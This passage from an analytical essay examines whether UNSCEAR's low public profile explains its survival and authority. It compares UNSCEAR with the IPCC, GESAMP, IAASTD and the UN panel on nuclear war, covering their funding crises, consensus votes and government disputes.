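Critics also accuse the IPCC of understating risks so that everyone can agree. The main dispute concerns the projections of sea-level rise in the fourth assessment, published in 2007. Research on how moving ice sheets might add to the rise was then new and uncertain. The climate scientist James Hansen argued that the chapter's authors discounted this work because they needed a consensus, and that this made their projections far too conservative. He blamed "scientific reticence", a reluctance among experts to explore extreme possibilities. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that governments needed a full account of the uncertainty more than they needed a consensus. An agreed central range may leave out unlikely outcomes that can matter a great deal to someone planning a sea wall.

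Mike Hulme, summarising this dispute in his book with De Pryck, traces it to uncertainties in different modelling strategies. Those uncertainties were real, and in 2021 the IPCC still had low confidence in whether, and how quickly, Antarctic ice sheets might contribute substantially to sea-level rise. The dispute is good evidence that a consensus can hide a serious risk when experts can't agree on its size. It doesn't show that the IPCC understates climate risks in general. That would require comparing many projections with what later happened.

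Visibility was not the obvious cause here. Hansen criticized the scientists who drafted the chapter, not the governments that approved the summary. A low-profile committee whose members had to agree would face the same temptation to leave out whatever they could not settle. Publicity may still have strengthened that temptation, since a mistake in a famous report is damaging, as the IPCC discovered in 2009 and 2010.

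But governments also change the summaries themselves. In 2014 they clashed over a graph that grouped countries' emissions by income and a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked. Both had implications for the negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement, and several governments did not want them in the summary. Frustrated authors suggested that it had become a summary by policymakers instead of one for them. The opinion article *Latest IPCC Report Downplays Risks and Hopeful Message* (Fielder Cook, 2023) makes a similar complaint about the sixth assessment, saying that governments weakened the language on cutting fossil fuels.

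These disputes arise because approving the summary commits governments to what it says, which is also why their approval is valuable. Governments fight hardest over the sentences they expect others to hold them to. If nobody were going to quote the summary, they would have less reason to dilute it, but approving it would also commit them to less.

Governments don't always get their way, and they don't all want a more cautious text. An American government reviewer found a diagram of dangerous levels of warming in the fourth assessment too prescriptive, while a German one wanted the chapter to engage more closely with the 2°C limit. Authors also have some power. The philosopher John Broome, an author of the fifth assessment, recalled that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the synthesis report. The authors threatened to resign, the delegates became more cooperative,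 and the two sides agreed the next day. De Pryck also finds that most government comments make the summary clearer.

The IPCC could become less cautious while remaining just as public. Its rules already allow formal minority reports on a summary, though hardly anyone uses them. Hulme suggests that it should encourage minority views and may also need voting or expert elicitation, in which specialists give structured judgements that make their disagreements explicit. In the sea-level dispute, elicitation could have shown governments how many experts feared a much larger rise, even though the authors could not agree on a figure.

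## Whether a low profile explains UNSCEAR's survival

UNSCEAR earned its authority in the 1950s and early 1960s, when fallout was front-page news. Public interest faded later, after most nuclear tests had moved underground. This timing is evidence against the idea that a low profile gave the Committee its authority.

### Standing first, obscurity later

In *Political Fallout*, the historian Toshihiro Higuchi traces the Committee's origins to Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 that contaminated hundreds of people, including the crew of a Japanese tuna boat. Japanese officials checked tuna against very strict limits to reassure consumers, but they found more contaminated fish and set off a national panic. Geneticists in the United States and the Soviet Union warned of inherited damage but had no institution for settling their disagreements.

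A movement of scientists then proposed a UN study of fallout that could lead to international regulation of nuclear tests. The United States and Britain also backed a UN committee, but wanted it to be purely technical, to keep fallout separate from the question of a test ban. The narrow mandate that UNSCEAR's defenders now admire therefore began partly as a way for the two countries to protect their nuclear testing programmes.

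The plan did not work as the two governments had hoped. Between 1956 and 1958 they used their superior research resources to try to steer the Committee towards a reassuring conclusion, but Japanese and Soviet scientists challenged them with growing success, helped by the discovery of highly contaminated rice in Japan. Higuchi argues that the changed understanding of fallout affected the nuclear powers' decisions to suspend testing. *From unscare to UNSCEAR* (Herran, 2013) describes diplomatic strategies and intelligence techniques for controlling both the Committee's debates and its public image. Governments' concern with that image suggests that the Committee was attracting public attention.

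UNSCEAR's best-known achievement dates from the least quiet period of its history. An IAEA history credits its first two major reports, submitted in 1958 and 1962, with laying the scientific grounds for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned all but underground nuclear tests. The IAEA is a close partner of the Committee and was marking its anniversary, so it may have overstated the reports' influence. Higuchi also gives weight to public distrust, antinuclear activists and the new technique of underground testing.

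A low profile could still have preserved an authority that publicity helped to build. The IAEA describes UNSCEAR as becoming the official international authority on radiation "over the decades", so some of its standing came later. But the end of most atmospheric testing removed both the main quarrel between governments and the main reason for newspapers to write about fallout. After that, we would expect calm meetings and few readers, even if the lack of readers did nothing to keep the meetings calm.

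The accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 are a partial test of this explanation, since they brought public attention back to radiation. UNSCEAR kept its mandate through both, and the General Assembly enlarged the Committee nine months after Fukushima. This is some evidence that the Committee can survive public controversy about its subject. It is weaker evidence that the Committee could survive attention to itself, since most newspaper readers would still not have heard of it.

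### Other explanations

Velasco and colleagues credit UNSCEAR's lasting authority mainly to institutional arrangements, and its General Assembly mandate is a good explanation of its survival. A UN committee with a standing mandate, whether famous or obscure, normally continues until the Assembly ends it. UNSCEAR's supporters therefore don't have to justify its existence every year, while an opponent would have to persuade other governments to abolish it.

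The mandate explains much less about why UNSCEAR's findings are accepted, because the Assembly could keep a committee going while everyone ignored its findings. Steady demand from the people who write safety standards is a better explanation. According to the IAEA, Werner Burkart, then one of its deputy heads, acknowledged in 2006 that the agency relied on UNSCEAR. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly called for the timely publication of two finished evaluations because other international organisations rely on the results. An agency that has built its standards on a series of estimates has good reason to want the same body to keep those estimates up to date.

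This demand has lasted partly because UNSCEAR's subject is narrow but permanent. Hospitals use more radiation than they did in 1955, people still breathe radon, and nuclear power stations still need dose limits. A committee that dealt only with fallout from weapons tests might have run out of work.

Funding from the UN regular budget is the least convincing explanation for all three parts of durability together. It may help acceptance, since the Committee doesn't have to rely on a few donors. According to the United Nations summary of the 2024 debate, Argentina's delegate similarly objected that paying for the work through a voluntary trust fund could affect UNSCEAR's independence. But the regular budget has twice not provided the resources the Committee needed to do its work.

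None of these explanations requires a low profile, though a low profile might have strengthened some of the factors they describe. For example, delegates may find it easier to renew a mandate without a vote when no campaign group is asking them to oppose it. UNSCEAR has had a low profile, a secure mandate and regular users together for about sixty years, so its history cannot show how much each contributed to its survival. Bodies with other combinations of these features are more informative.

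### The IPCC's crisis of 2009 and 2010

The IPCC has faced much more public criticism. In November 2009, shortly before a UN climate summit in Copenhagen, someone published more than a thousand emails taken from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. Several of the unit's scientists had contributed to IPCC reports. Critics claimed the emails showed scientists manipulating data. Later inquiries cleared the scientists of this, although one criticised their lack of openness.

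In January 2010 the IPCC admitted a mistake in its 2007 assessment, which had said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The date came from a report by the campaign group WWF and had no sound scientific basis. The claim was in a long technical chapter, not in the Summary for Policymakers. Expert and government reviewers had questioned the passage before publication, but the authors did not correct it.

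The UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The council reported in August 2010 that the assessment process had been successful overall, but that its management and some of its procedures needed reform. Over the next two years the IPCC:

- set up an executive committee to act between meetings of the full Panel;
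- adopted a conflict-of-interest policy and a procedure for correcting errors;
- tightened its rules on sources from outside scientific journals and its guidance on describing uncertainty;
- adopted a communications strategy, and limited its chair and other senior officers to one term in the same post.

The IPCC survived with its mandate intact. It completed its fifth assessment in 2013 and 2014, and in 2015 governments trusted it enough to request the special report on 1.5°C. A scientific assessment body therefore does not need a low profile to survive, keep working and have governments accept its findings.

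Publicity made one IPCC mistake much more damaging. A wrong date for glacier loss in a long report became international news and cast doubt on work that had nothing to do with glaciers. A comparable mistake in an UNSCEAR annex might have led only to a correction that few people noticed. It might also have stood for longer than the glacier claim, which had been in print for more than two years when the IPCC withdrew it. Public pressure helped push the IPCC into reforms, but UNSCEAR revised its governing principles and written procedures in 2023 without a scandal.

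### Assessments of farming and the sea

The agricultural assessment of 2005–2008, known as IAASTD, was far less famous than the IPCC. The United States, Canada and Australia still objected to its conclusions, so low visibility is not enough to secure acceptance. The project's end is weak evidence about survival, because the World Bank and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which started it, never meant it to be permanent. But after it ended, no standing body remained to answer the objections or return to the disputed findings in a later report.

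GESAMP, the Joint Group of Experts on the Scientific Aspects of Marine Environmental Protection, is a better match for UNSCEAR. Several UN agencies have sponsored it since 1969. Its members serve as individual experts, and few people outside the field have heard of it. One of its working groups rates the hazards of chemicals that ships carry in bulk, and the International Maritime Organization uses the ratings in its rules on pollution from ships.

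GESAMP has lasted for more than fifty years without a mandate of its own from the General Assembly. This suggests that regular users can sustain an expert group even when its institutional position is weaker than UNSCEAR's. But GESAMP also has a low profile, so we cannot use its case to separate the effect of regular users from the effect of a low profile.

| | Public profile | Mandate | Main source of money | Regular users | Result |
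|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCEAR | High at first, low since the 1960s | Standing, from the General Assembly | UN regular budget | Authors of radiation standards | Survives with too few staff |
| IPCC | High | Standing, from WMO and UNEP | Voluntary contributions | Climate negotiators and officials who count emissions | Survived a public crisis and reformed |
| GESAMP | Low | Standing, from several UN agencies | Sponsoring agencies | Shipping regulators | Survives |
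| IAASTD | Fairly low | Single project | Sponsoring agencies and donors | None comparable | Finished, but some governments rejected its conclusions |

In these four cases, survival is more closely associated with a standing mandate and regular users than with public profile. Four cases can't establish a general rule, especially because obscure committees that closed are easy to overlook. A stronger test would compare how long obscure and prominent committees survived among all the expert committees the UN has created since 1945, allowing for differences in mandate and funding.

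### The 2002 budget crisis

A committee can survive and still be unable to do its work. UNSCEAR's budget for the two years 2002–2003 was $674,000, roughly half what it had been a decade earlier, according to Physics Today's *Radiation Assessment at Risk* (2002). The Committee cancelled its annual meeting in spring 2002 and planned to meet only once in the two years.

The cuts fell most heavily on outside consultants, who analyse the scientific literature for the Committee's reports. Money for their travel and fees had been $180,000 ten years earlier. It fell to $52,000 in 2000–2001 and then halved, leaving about a seventh of the original amount. Norman Gentner, the Committee's scientific secretary, said it had become impossible to function.

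Gentner attributed the squeeze to wider cost-cutting at the UN, but thought UNSCEAR had been especially vulnerable because it had no leader during the previous budget negotiations. Its relations with its host, UNEP, did not help. People involved with the Committee described those relations to Physics Today in terms ranging from "neutral" to "benign neglect" to "a divorce would help".

Zbigniew Jaworowski, Poland's representative, believed instead that the cuts were a response to UNSCEAR's 2000 report, which he summarised as having found practically no adverse radiation effects among people exposed to fallout from Chernobyl. He offered no evidence for this motive, and his summary left out the rise in thyroid cancer that the report had described among people exposed as children. Gentner's explanation is simpler and fits the dates better, because the long decline in funding had begun well before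 2000.

Jaworowski (2003), in *UNSCEAR Back on the Job*, also described the recovery. After protests in several scientific publications about the cuts, the General Assembly pressed UNEP in late 2002 to reconsider and increase UNSCEAR's funding. Funding resumed, and the Committee met in Vienna in January 2003. He considered Gentner the driving force behind the recovery.

This counts against the idea that a low profile protects a committee, because UNSCEAR's supporters drew attention to it when it was in trouble, and funding improved soon afterwards. The timing doesn't prove that the publicity worked. Brazil's diplomats were already planning to raise the matter at the Assembly, and Jaworowski was a partisan witness who wanted the Committee to help overturn the accepted model of radiation risk. The publicity was also modest. Physicists reading their professional magazine are much closer to UNSCEAR's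 usual audience than to the public that followed the fallout controversy, so the episode shows the value of specialist allies who are willing to complain.

### The staffing crisis of 2024–2026

UNSCEAR's more recent difficulties began before the UN's hiring freeze. By 2019, a delay in recruiting the scientific secretary had already harmed its work, according to a UN summary of what Gillian Hirth, then the chair, told delegates. In 2023 the General Assembly acknowledged the Committee's growing concern about a continuing decline in money for consultants. It agreed to increase the regular budget that year, but Baatout, UNSCEAR's chair, told delegates in 2024 that the Committee's 2024 allocation had been reduced. She was grateful for voluntary contributions but called them unpredictable and unsustainable.

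The freeze took effect across the UN Secretariat on 3 March 2025. UNSCEAR's secretariat had completed recruitment for two posts, but the approved candidates could not start. The secretariat used its trust fund to pay two key staff members while it waited for the freeze to end, but the money ran out first. Both lost their jobs, one in January 2026 and the other in May.

The trust fund was a poor substitute for a regular budget. OIOS found that the fund held $345,064 at the start of 2024. Over the next two years the secretariat spent $490,791, more than twice what governments paid in, mainly on salaries and travel. By 31 March 2026 only $3,651 was left.

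UNSCEAR's Secretary left in February. In March, four of the eight regular posts were vacant, including the Secretary's, and one of the remaining four staff was on extended sick leave. The Committee postponed the annual session planned for May 2026 and could not approve timelines for new evaluations. It had planned to decide at that session when to start work on radiation and the immune system, and on wildlife's exposure to radiation.

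The secretariat still met all three of its performance targets for 2024 and 2025, which covered submitting reports on evaluations and preparing meeting notes. Attendees of the 2024 session who answered a survey were also satisfied with the secretariat's services. The staff may well have done good work in difficult conditions, but results on these targets gave little indication that the secretariat would soon be unable to support an annual meeting.

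The Committee also had a dispute with its host, UNEP. The memorandum that set out their relationship dates from 1977, and OIOS considered much of it outdated. In June 2025 the Committee complained that UNEP seemed to be moving from providing administrative support towards making UNSCEAR serve UNEP's own programme of work, which the Committee regarded as a threat to its independence. Its Bureau, dissatisfied with a series of administrative problems, took them to UNEP's Executive Director, the UN Controller and the General Assembly because there was no agreed way to track and settle them.

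UNEP was not to blame for everything. OIOS found that the secretariat received its budget allotments in full and on time, although the Bureau had complained that they were late and inadequate. UNEP had also asked for exceptions to the hiring restrictions. OIOS made only one recommendation, that UNEP and the Committee agree on a document setting out their responsibilities and a procedure for handling complaints. UNEP accepted it and expects to carry it out by the end of March 2028.

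### Obscurity or the UN's cash crisis

The immediate cause of the breakdown in 2026 was the UN's shortage of cash. The hiring freeze covered the whole Secretariat, so UNSCEAR would have faced it even if it had been famous. The freeze also affected bodies with much better-known subjects. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child partly cancelled a meeting planned for September 2025, according to Child Rights Connect's *102nd pre-session is partially cancelled*, and provisionally moved its work on four countries to the following February. IISD reported that the Secretary-General proposed a UN budget for 2026 that was $577 million, or 15.1 per cent, below the 2025 level.

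The freeze damaged UNSCEAR far more than it would have damaged a larger office, because four vacancies were half of its secretariat. The Committee had also entered the crisis with little in reserve after years of concern about consultants and late recruitment. Obscurity may have contributed to that weakness, since a government gains little credit at home for funding a committee that its voters have never heard of. The ten countries that contributed to the trust fund in 2024 and 2025 gave only about $23,000 each on average, but this is not direct evidence that obscurity limited funding. A government could equally have decided that UNSCEAR should rely on its regular budget.

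Diplomats knew about the problem. The European Union's *EU Statement* (2025) called for stable funding and stressed the importance of filling the vacant posts. In December 2025 the General Assembly recognised that continuing the freeze would harm the Committee and delay its work, and said it strongly expected UNEP to complete the recruitment. The posts were still empty three months later.

Part of the reason may be that the delegates who admire UNSCEAR don't handle its budget. The General Assembly's Fourth Committee debates its work, but the Fifth Committee deals with budgets and administration, and there UNSCEAR competes with every other claim on UN money. Better publicity might help, though it would probably have to reach finance ministries. One could test whether obscurity made matters worse by comparing UNSCEAR with better-known small UN secretariats to see which obtained exceptions to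 the freeze or emergency money from donors.

### A possible change of host

In its December 2025 resolution, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to assess, as part of the UN80 reform programme, other ways of providing UNSCEAR's secretariat. The European Union supported this, saying it could help preserve the integrity of the Committee's work.

On 21 October 2026 the Fourth Committee approved by consensus a resolution that rearranges UNSCEAR's institutional support and raises the possibility of admitting more members, according to Tin Tức's *Việt Nam phát biểu tại Ủy ban 4*. The article does not name a new host or give a date for a transfer. In the same debate, Viet Nam, speaking for the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, expressed concern about UNSCEAR's financial and operational difficulties, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam reaffirms ASEAN support for UN radiation scientific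 committee*.

A different host could settle the dispute over UNSCEAR's independence, but the Committee would still need money and permission to hire. Adding members would also raise its operating costs. When delegates considered this in 2019, they asked the Secretary-General to strengthen support for the Committee "within existing resources". If they did the same now, a secretariat that recently had half its posts vacant would have to serve a larger committee.

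## Whether quiet work keeps rival states at the table

The October 2026 resolution passed by consensus, as the Fourth Committee's resolutions on UNSCEAR had in 2023 and 2024. The 2019 resolution, which Ukraine co-sponsored, also passed by consensus, according to UN General Assembly records. Between 2019 and 2026 Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and China and Japan quarrelled over water from the wrecked Fukushima power station, but none of the four countries broke the consensus. In 2024 Canada's delegate, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said UNSCEAR had kept the committee's support "in an increasingly divided world", according to the United Nations summary.

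The annual consensus resolution is good evidence that rival governments want UNSCEAR to continue, but weaker evidence that they accept its findings. In it, governments commend the Committee, reaffirm its role and ask for money, but they do not endorse any particular estimate of a dose or a risk. A government that thought an annex was wrong could therefore still let the resolution pass, since consensus requires only that nobody objects strongly enough to demand a vote. Some governments do voice support. At the October 2026 meeting, VietnamPlus reported, many delegations stressed the Committee's scientific independence, and Pakistan's delegate told the UN General Assembly committee that UNSCEAR needed steady funding and more public outreach.

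Attendance at UNSCEAR's own meetings may be a better sign of cooperation than praise in New York. At most one member state missed the June 2023 session, sixteen months into the full-scale war in Ukraine.

Governments do not agree so easily on every issue involving radiation. In December 2025 Ukraine and Belarus proposed rival General Assembly resolutions on the Chernobyl disaster. United Nations records show that the Assembly had to vote on which to consider first, and then adopted Ukraine's by 97 votes to 8. According to The Gaze's *Ukraine Secures UN Backing for Chornobyl Resolution Despite Unusual US Opposition*, the text expressed "serious concern" about a Russian drone strike on the structure covering the destroyed reactor. It also made the Ukrainian spelling, Chornobyl, standard in UN documents. UNSCEAR has evaluated the same accident, but it estimates doses and illnesses and does not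 assign blame.

Nuclear weapons also divide governments. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *2025 Resolution* (2025) reports that 170 states voted for a resolution to arrange a meeting on help for victims of nuclear weapons use and testing. Four states opposed it, and China and the United States were among those that abstained.

| General Assembly text | Result | Voted against |
|---|---|---|
| UNSCEAR's work, 2023, 2024 and 2026 (in the Fourth Committee) | Approved without a vote | Nobody |
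| New panel on the effects of nuclear war, December 2024 | 136 to 3 | France, Russia, United Kingdom |
| Meeting on victims of nuclear weapons, 2025 | 170 to 4 | France, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom |
| Chernobyl disaster, December 2025 | 97 to 8 | Belarus, China, Cuba, Nicaragua, Niger, North Korea, Russia, United States |

### Disputes within the consensus

UNSCEAR debates also involve conflict. When Russia's delegate objected in 2024 to studying nuclear conflict, she also called it unacceptable to include "political value judgements" and topics outside the mandate in the Committee's report, which suggests she thought such material had already appeared in UNSCEAR's documents. In the same debate, Ukraine's delegate praised the Committee for research that covered the potential impact of military actions on nuclear safety. The two countries were at war and disagreed about whether war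 belonged on UNSCEAR's agenda, yet neither forced a vote. Both could support the Committee through the resolution, which left that question unsettled.

The Chinese and Japanese delegates clashed more directly in October 2023. China's delegate called the disposal of contaminated water from Fukushima a matter of global public health and wanted long-term monitoring of its effects on the ocean. Japan's delegate used her right of reply to say that Japan was already monitoring the water, had found no anomalies and measured concentrations far below regulatory limits. In the United Nations summary, neither delegate disputes an UNSCEAR estimate, and UNSCEAR had no power to settle their existing quarrel.

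The longest-running dispute has been over who may join UNSCEAR. In 2006 Pakistan's delegation told the UN General Assembly that it welcomed moves to open up the membership. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Input Sought on Financial, Administrative Implications of Scientific Committee's Increased Membership* (2007) reports that delegates wanted to know what a larger Committee would cost. Another United Nations summary records that Pakistan, still waiting for a seat, complained about ideas for restricting membership, and that Belarus offered to contribute. The United Nations' *Amid 'Renaissance of Nuclear Energy', Users Eager to Evaluate Risk* reports that by 2010 several delegations were asking for expansion while warning against any attempt to politicise the Committee's work.

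Six more states joined after the Assembly's decision in 2011, five years after Pakistan's statement. The argument over membership then began again. The United Nations recorded that four more countries were attending as observers by 2018, and the 2019 resolution included invitations to Algeria, Iran, Norway and the United Arab Emirates. The October 2026 resolution has reopened the question of membership.

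This dispute is better evidence of UNSCEAR's standing than the annual praise, because states don't usually spend years trying to join a committee they consider worthless. But it also shows how few governments take part in the scientific work. Most of the states that approve the resolution in New York have no seat in the plenary that approves the annexes. UNSCEAR's 31 delegations also include fewer potential objectors than the IPCC's 195 governments, which may partly explain the calm.

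### The panel on nuclear war

UNSCEAR may have kept its consensus by avoiding the subjects that would break it. The General Assembly's 2024 decision to create a separate panel on nuclear war is one way to test this, because the panel's subject overlaps with UNSCEAR's and governments had to take a recorded position on creating the panel.

Ireland and New Zealand proposed the panel. The UN General Assembly resolution that set it up, *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024), gives two main reasons: alarm at the renewed prospect of a nuclear war, and major advances in scientific modelling since the UN's last study of the subject, in 1988.

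The Secretary-General appointed the panel's 21 members after a public call for candidates. They do not represent their governments. One of them works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a centre of American nuclear weapons research, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War*. The panel must examine what a nuclear war would do to the climate, the environment, public health, farming and the world economy, over periods from days to decades. It can review existing studies and commission new ones. The Assembly will consider its report in 2027.

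The proposal first went to the First Committee, which handles disarmament. That committee adopts resolutions by majority vote, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Conclude Annual Disarmament Discussion*, so no state could block the panel alone. It approved the text by 144 votes to 3, with 30 abstentions. The roll call for the UN General Assembly's *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024) shows that the full Assembly adopted it on 24 December by 136 votes to 3, with 29 abstentions.

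France, Russia and the United Kingdom, all nuclear powers, voted against it both times. China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote in favour. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan abstained, as did Ukraine, while the United States abstained in committee and did not vote in December. Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024) reports that France and the United Kingdom tried to persuade other NATO members to vote against the panel. They did so without success, and Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Norway all voted for it. Russia voted with two of its main opponents, so the vote did not follow the usual split between Russia and the West.

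The British government argued that the devastating consequences of nuclear war were already well known, according to The Guardian's *UK says it voted against UN nuclear war panel*. This is true of the immediate destruction, but the argument is less persuasive for the effects on climate and food, because models of both have improved a great deal since 1988. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, saw "no good rationale" for opposing an independent study, according to the group's *UN Committee Advances Study of Nuclear War Effects Without US Support* (2024).

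UNSCEAR, with its long experience of fallout, could have done part of the panel's work. But a radiation committee has no special knowledge of how smoke from burning cities would affect harvests, or how a food shortage would spread through world trade. Because the question was so broad, there would have been good reason for a separate panel even if every government had wanted the answer. The Assembly asked UNSCEAR only to support the panel with expertise, studies and data, alongside the IAEA, the World Health Organization and others.

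The breadth of the subject does not explain why UNSCEAR did not update the radiological part itself. Russia's delegate spoke of "attempts" to study the radiological consequences of nuclear conflicts, so some people apparently wanted the Committee to do it. A plenary that includes France, Russia and the United Kingdom would have had to approve any such annex. The annex would also have competed with evaluations that a badly understaffed secretariat had already postponed. Nobody can say how much each obstacle mattered, but Russia's opposition alone would have made the work difficult.

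The objection is therefore partly right. UNSCEAR's consensus depends to some extent on what the Committee leaves out. But it has still evaluated Chernobyl and Fukushima, accidents that caused bitter public arguments and mattered greatly to several member states. It can apparently assess a disputed event if governments agree that the question is about doses and their effects, but it has more trouble when a member sees the question itself as political.

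UNSCEAR's defenders can reply that it needs a narrow agenda to keep all sides present. For this committee, keeping them may be worth narrowing the agenda. UNSCEAR gets much of its information on people's exposure from national governments, and data from a large nuclear power would be harder to replace than a chapter author. If Russia left over a study of nuclear war, the Committee might also lose Russia's help with medical exposure and nuclear power stations. The nuclear war panel relies more on published research and modelling, so it can work without the support of the governments that voted against it.

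But keeping rival states at the table doesn't help answer a question that nobody is allowed to ask. The UN went 36 years between its 1988 study of the effects of nuclear war and the decision to start another, although UNSCEAR was available throughout to examine at least the radiation. A narrow committee does less harm if another body can take up what it leaves out. In this case, that required a majority willing to overrule three nuclear-armed states.

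The panel has also worked more openly than UNSCEAR. Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) describes a consultation the panel held at UN headquarters in April 2026 with governments, scientists and campaigners. France, Russia and the United Kingdom opposed the panel before it had members or held public events, so its profile cannot have caused the split, although they may have expected its report to attract attention. Their reaction to that report in 2027 will show more about the value of unanimity. If they engage with the findings, UNSCEAR may have been too cautious about the radiological part, but if they dismiss them because they never agreed to the study, the case for a narrow agenda will look stronger.

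### The IPCC's timetable dispute

Several governments that cooperate quietly in UNSCEAR are in open dispute at the IPCC. Since 2024 the Panel has failed at six sessions in a row to agree when its three working groups should publish their reports for the seventh assessment. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is 'unprecedented' in IPCC history* (2025) was already calling the deadlock unprecedented after the October 2025 session in Lima.

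The argument is about whether the reports should come out in time for the second global stocktake, a 2028 review of how far countries have collectively met the aims of the Paris Agreement. Many European governments, small island states and the least developed countries want them to. At the Addis Ababa session in October 2026, Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus wanted the reports on impacts and on mitigation in 2029, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026). AFP's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026) also counts China among the countries pushing for 2029.

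These governments say that a compressed timetable would overburden authors, reviewers and officials, especially in developing countries. Some also object on principle to organising scientific work around a political event. Bomzan (2026) presents the dispute this way in *IPCC's AR7 Timeline Impasse Persists Over 'Science' Versus 'Politics' Divide* and calls the link to the stocktake controversial. On the other side, ministers from 35 mostly European and small island countries openly criticised "those whose entrenched interests are at odds with reducing greenhouse gases".

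The concern about workload is reasonable, because a small delegation may have only a few people to review thousands of pages. Zambia's practical suggestion was to publish before the stocktake but avoid overlapping reviews and give developing countries more help. But governments had already considered a compromise with longer timelines at the Lima session, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *63rd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-63)* (2025) reports that positions on both sides remained entrenched. More review time should have narrowed the gap if lack of time had been the main obstacle.

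The dispute has since spread to other business. In March 2026 the provisional agenda for the Bangkok session left out the timetable, and a group of countries including Algeria, China, Egypt, Kenya and India objected until the Panel added it, according to Carbon Brief's *Frustrating and disappointing meeting leaves AR7 timeline in deadlock*. In Addis Ababa the chair, Jim Skea, suspended the session without agreement on the timetable or the 2027 budget. After the session resumed in December, News.at's *Weltklimarat kann weiterarbeiten* reported that the Panel could continue working but had put off the timetable again, to a March 2027 meeting in Singapore.

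A researcher with three decades of IPCC experience, writing in bianet's *Holding climate science hostage* (2026), accuses several governments of using the consensus rule to slow the panel's work. A consensus rule lets any state obstruct, but a state needs a reason to do so, and the same kind of rule has not caused this trouble for UNSCEAR's annual resolution.

Closed meetings did not help the IPCC reach agreement, although defenders of private deliberation would expect delegates to concede more easily in private. The meetings are an imperfect test of that argument because the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin* reports from inside the sessions and names the countries that take each position, so delegates know that people at home can find out what they said.

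### The US withdrawal

The United States had stopped taking part in some of these meetings before it formally withdrew. Dawn's *Nations fail to break deadlock on UN climate report timing* reports that US envoys missed the session in Hangzhou in early 2025. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered departments to stop participating in and funding 66 international organisations. The list in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) includes the IPCC, IPBES and the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, but not UNSCEAR. It also includes the UN University, which published Velasco and colleagues' praise of UNSCEAR in 2025.

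UNSCEAR's obscurity in Washington is unlikely to be the whole reason it was not on Trump's withdrawal list. He ordered withdrawal from other little-known bodies, including the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, the International Cotton Advisory Committee and the Forum of European National Highway Research Laboratories. The IAEA, which is much better known than UNSCEAR, is not on the list.

The White House's stated reasons concerned policy more than publicity. It said that many of the organisations promoted "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs", according to JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026). The IPCC's profile could still have contributed. Its rules require it not to prescribe policy, but campaigners and negotiators have used it publicly for years, which may have made it look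 like part of a political programme. UNSCEAR's subject lies outside the climate dispute and radiation regulators need its estimates, which explains its absence from the list at least as well as a lack of attention does.

UNSCEAR may not be permanently safe either. In the January order, Trump said that he was still reviewing further findings by the Secretary of State.

Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) reported in March that the withdrawal had put the IPCC's budget under significant pressure. This happened because the IPCC relies on voluntary contributions, and it would have happened to an obscure body funded the same way.

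### Profile and economic stakes

The IPCC is more visible than UNSCEAR, and its subject affects far more of the world economy. Either difference may lead a government to resist the IPCC's work, so comparing the two bodies cannot separate the effect of publicity from that of economic stakes. Comparing different pieces of work within one body is more useful.

UNSCEAR's subjects all receive little public attention, but some cause more conflict than others. The Committee approved its evaluations of second cancers and public exposure in the same year that Russia rejected the study of nuclear conflict. Radiotherapy patients and victims of a nuclear war may suffer similar biological damage, but only a study of nuclear war would bear on a government's reasons for keeping nuclear weapons. If Russia's objection had a material motive, it was more military than economic, so money is not the only stake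 that matters.

The eight IPCC governments that wanted publication in 2029 focused on the reports about impacts and mitigation. Those reports cover subjects such as adaptation, finance, loss and damage, and emission cuts, and their findings can support claims for payment or pressure on an industry. The physical science report was not their focus, though it also gets wide publicity. This pattern fits a dispute about economic interests better than a general dislike of public attention.

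Governments have also fought over an IPCC document that hardly anyone outside the field will read. According to Carbon Brief, a methodology report on technologies for removing carbon dioxide from the air was a sticking point before delegates reached a compromise in Lima. Rules for counting removals can affect how close a country appears to be to its climate target, so governments had a stake in what the report said.

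This evidence suggests that the stakes explain more of the conflict than publicity does, though publicity may still make it worse. The date of the seventh assessment matters because other governments and campaigners could use the findings at the stocktake, and a government that expects to look bad there has a reason to delay them. But the formal link to a negotiation would create some of that incentive even without press coverage. If governments had to use each UNSCEAR evaluation in talks on closing nuclear power stations, delegates would probably argue about its publication date too.

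## What a low profile costs in influence and public trust

People who write radiation rules already know and use UNSCEAR's work, so its low profile does little to reduce its influence with them. Residents of Fukushima, by contrast, had to decide after 2011 whether to believe its conclusions about their own children's health.

### From an annex to a national rule

Several other bodies usually handle an estimate after UNSCEAR publishes it in an annex. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent organisation of specialists, considers the evidence when it recommends how to protect people. The IAEA and its partners then write international safety standards, and governments adapt these into national law. The people involved often meet long before the standards reach national law. According to UNSCEAR, the expert group on second cancers included observers from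 the ICRP, the IAEA and the World Health Organization, so some future users of the annex saw it being drafted.

A finding about radon shows the early part of this route. Regulators measure how much radon people breathe and multiply it by a dose conversion factor to get a radiation dose they can compare with doses from other sources. If they doubled the factor, the calculated radon dose for workers in every mine would double. Some mines might then exceed a legal limit even though their air had not changed.

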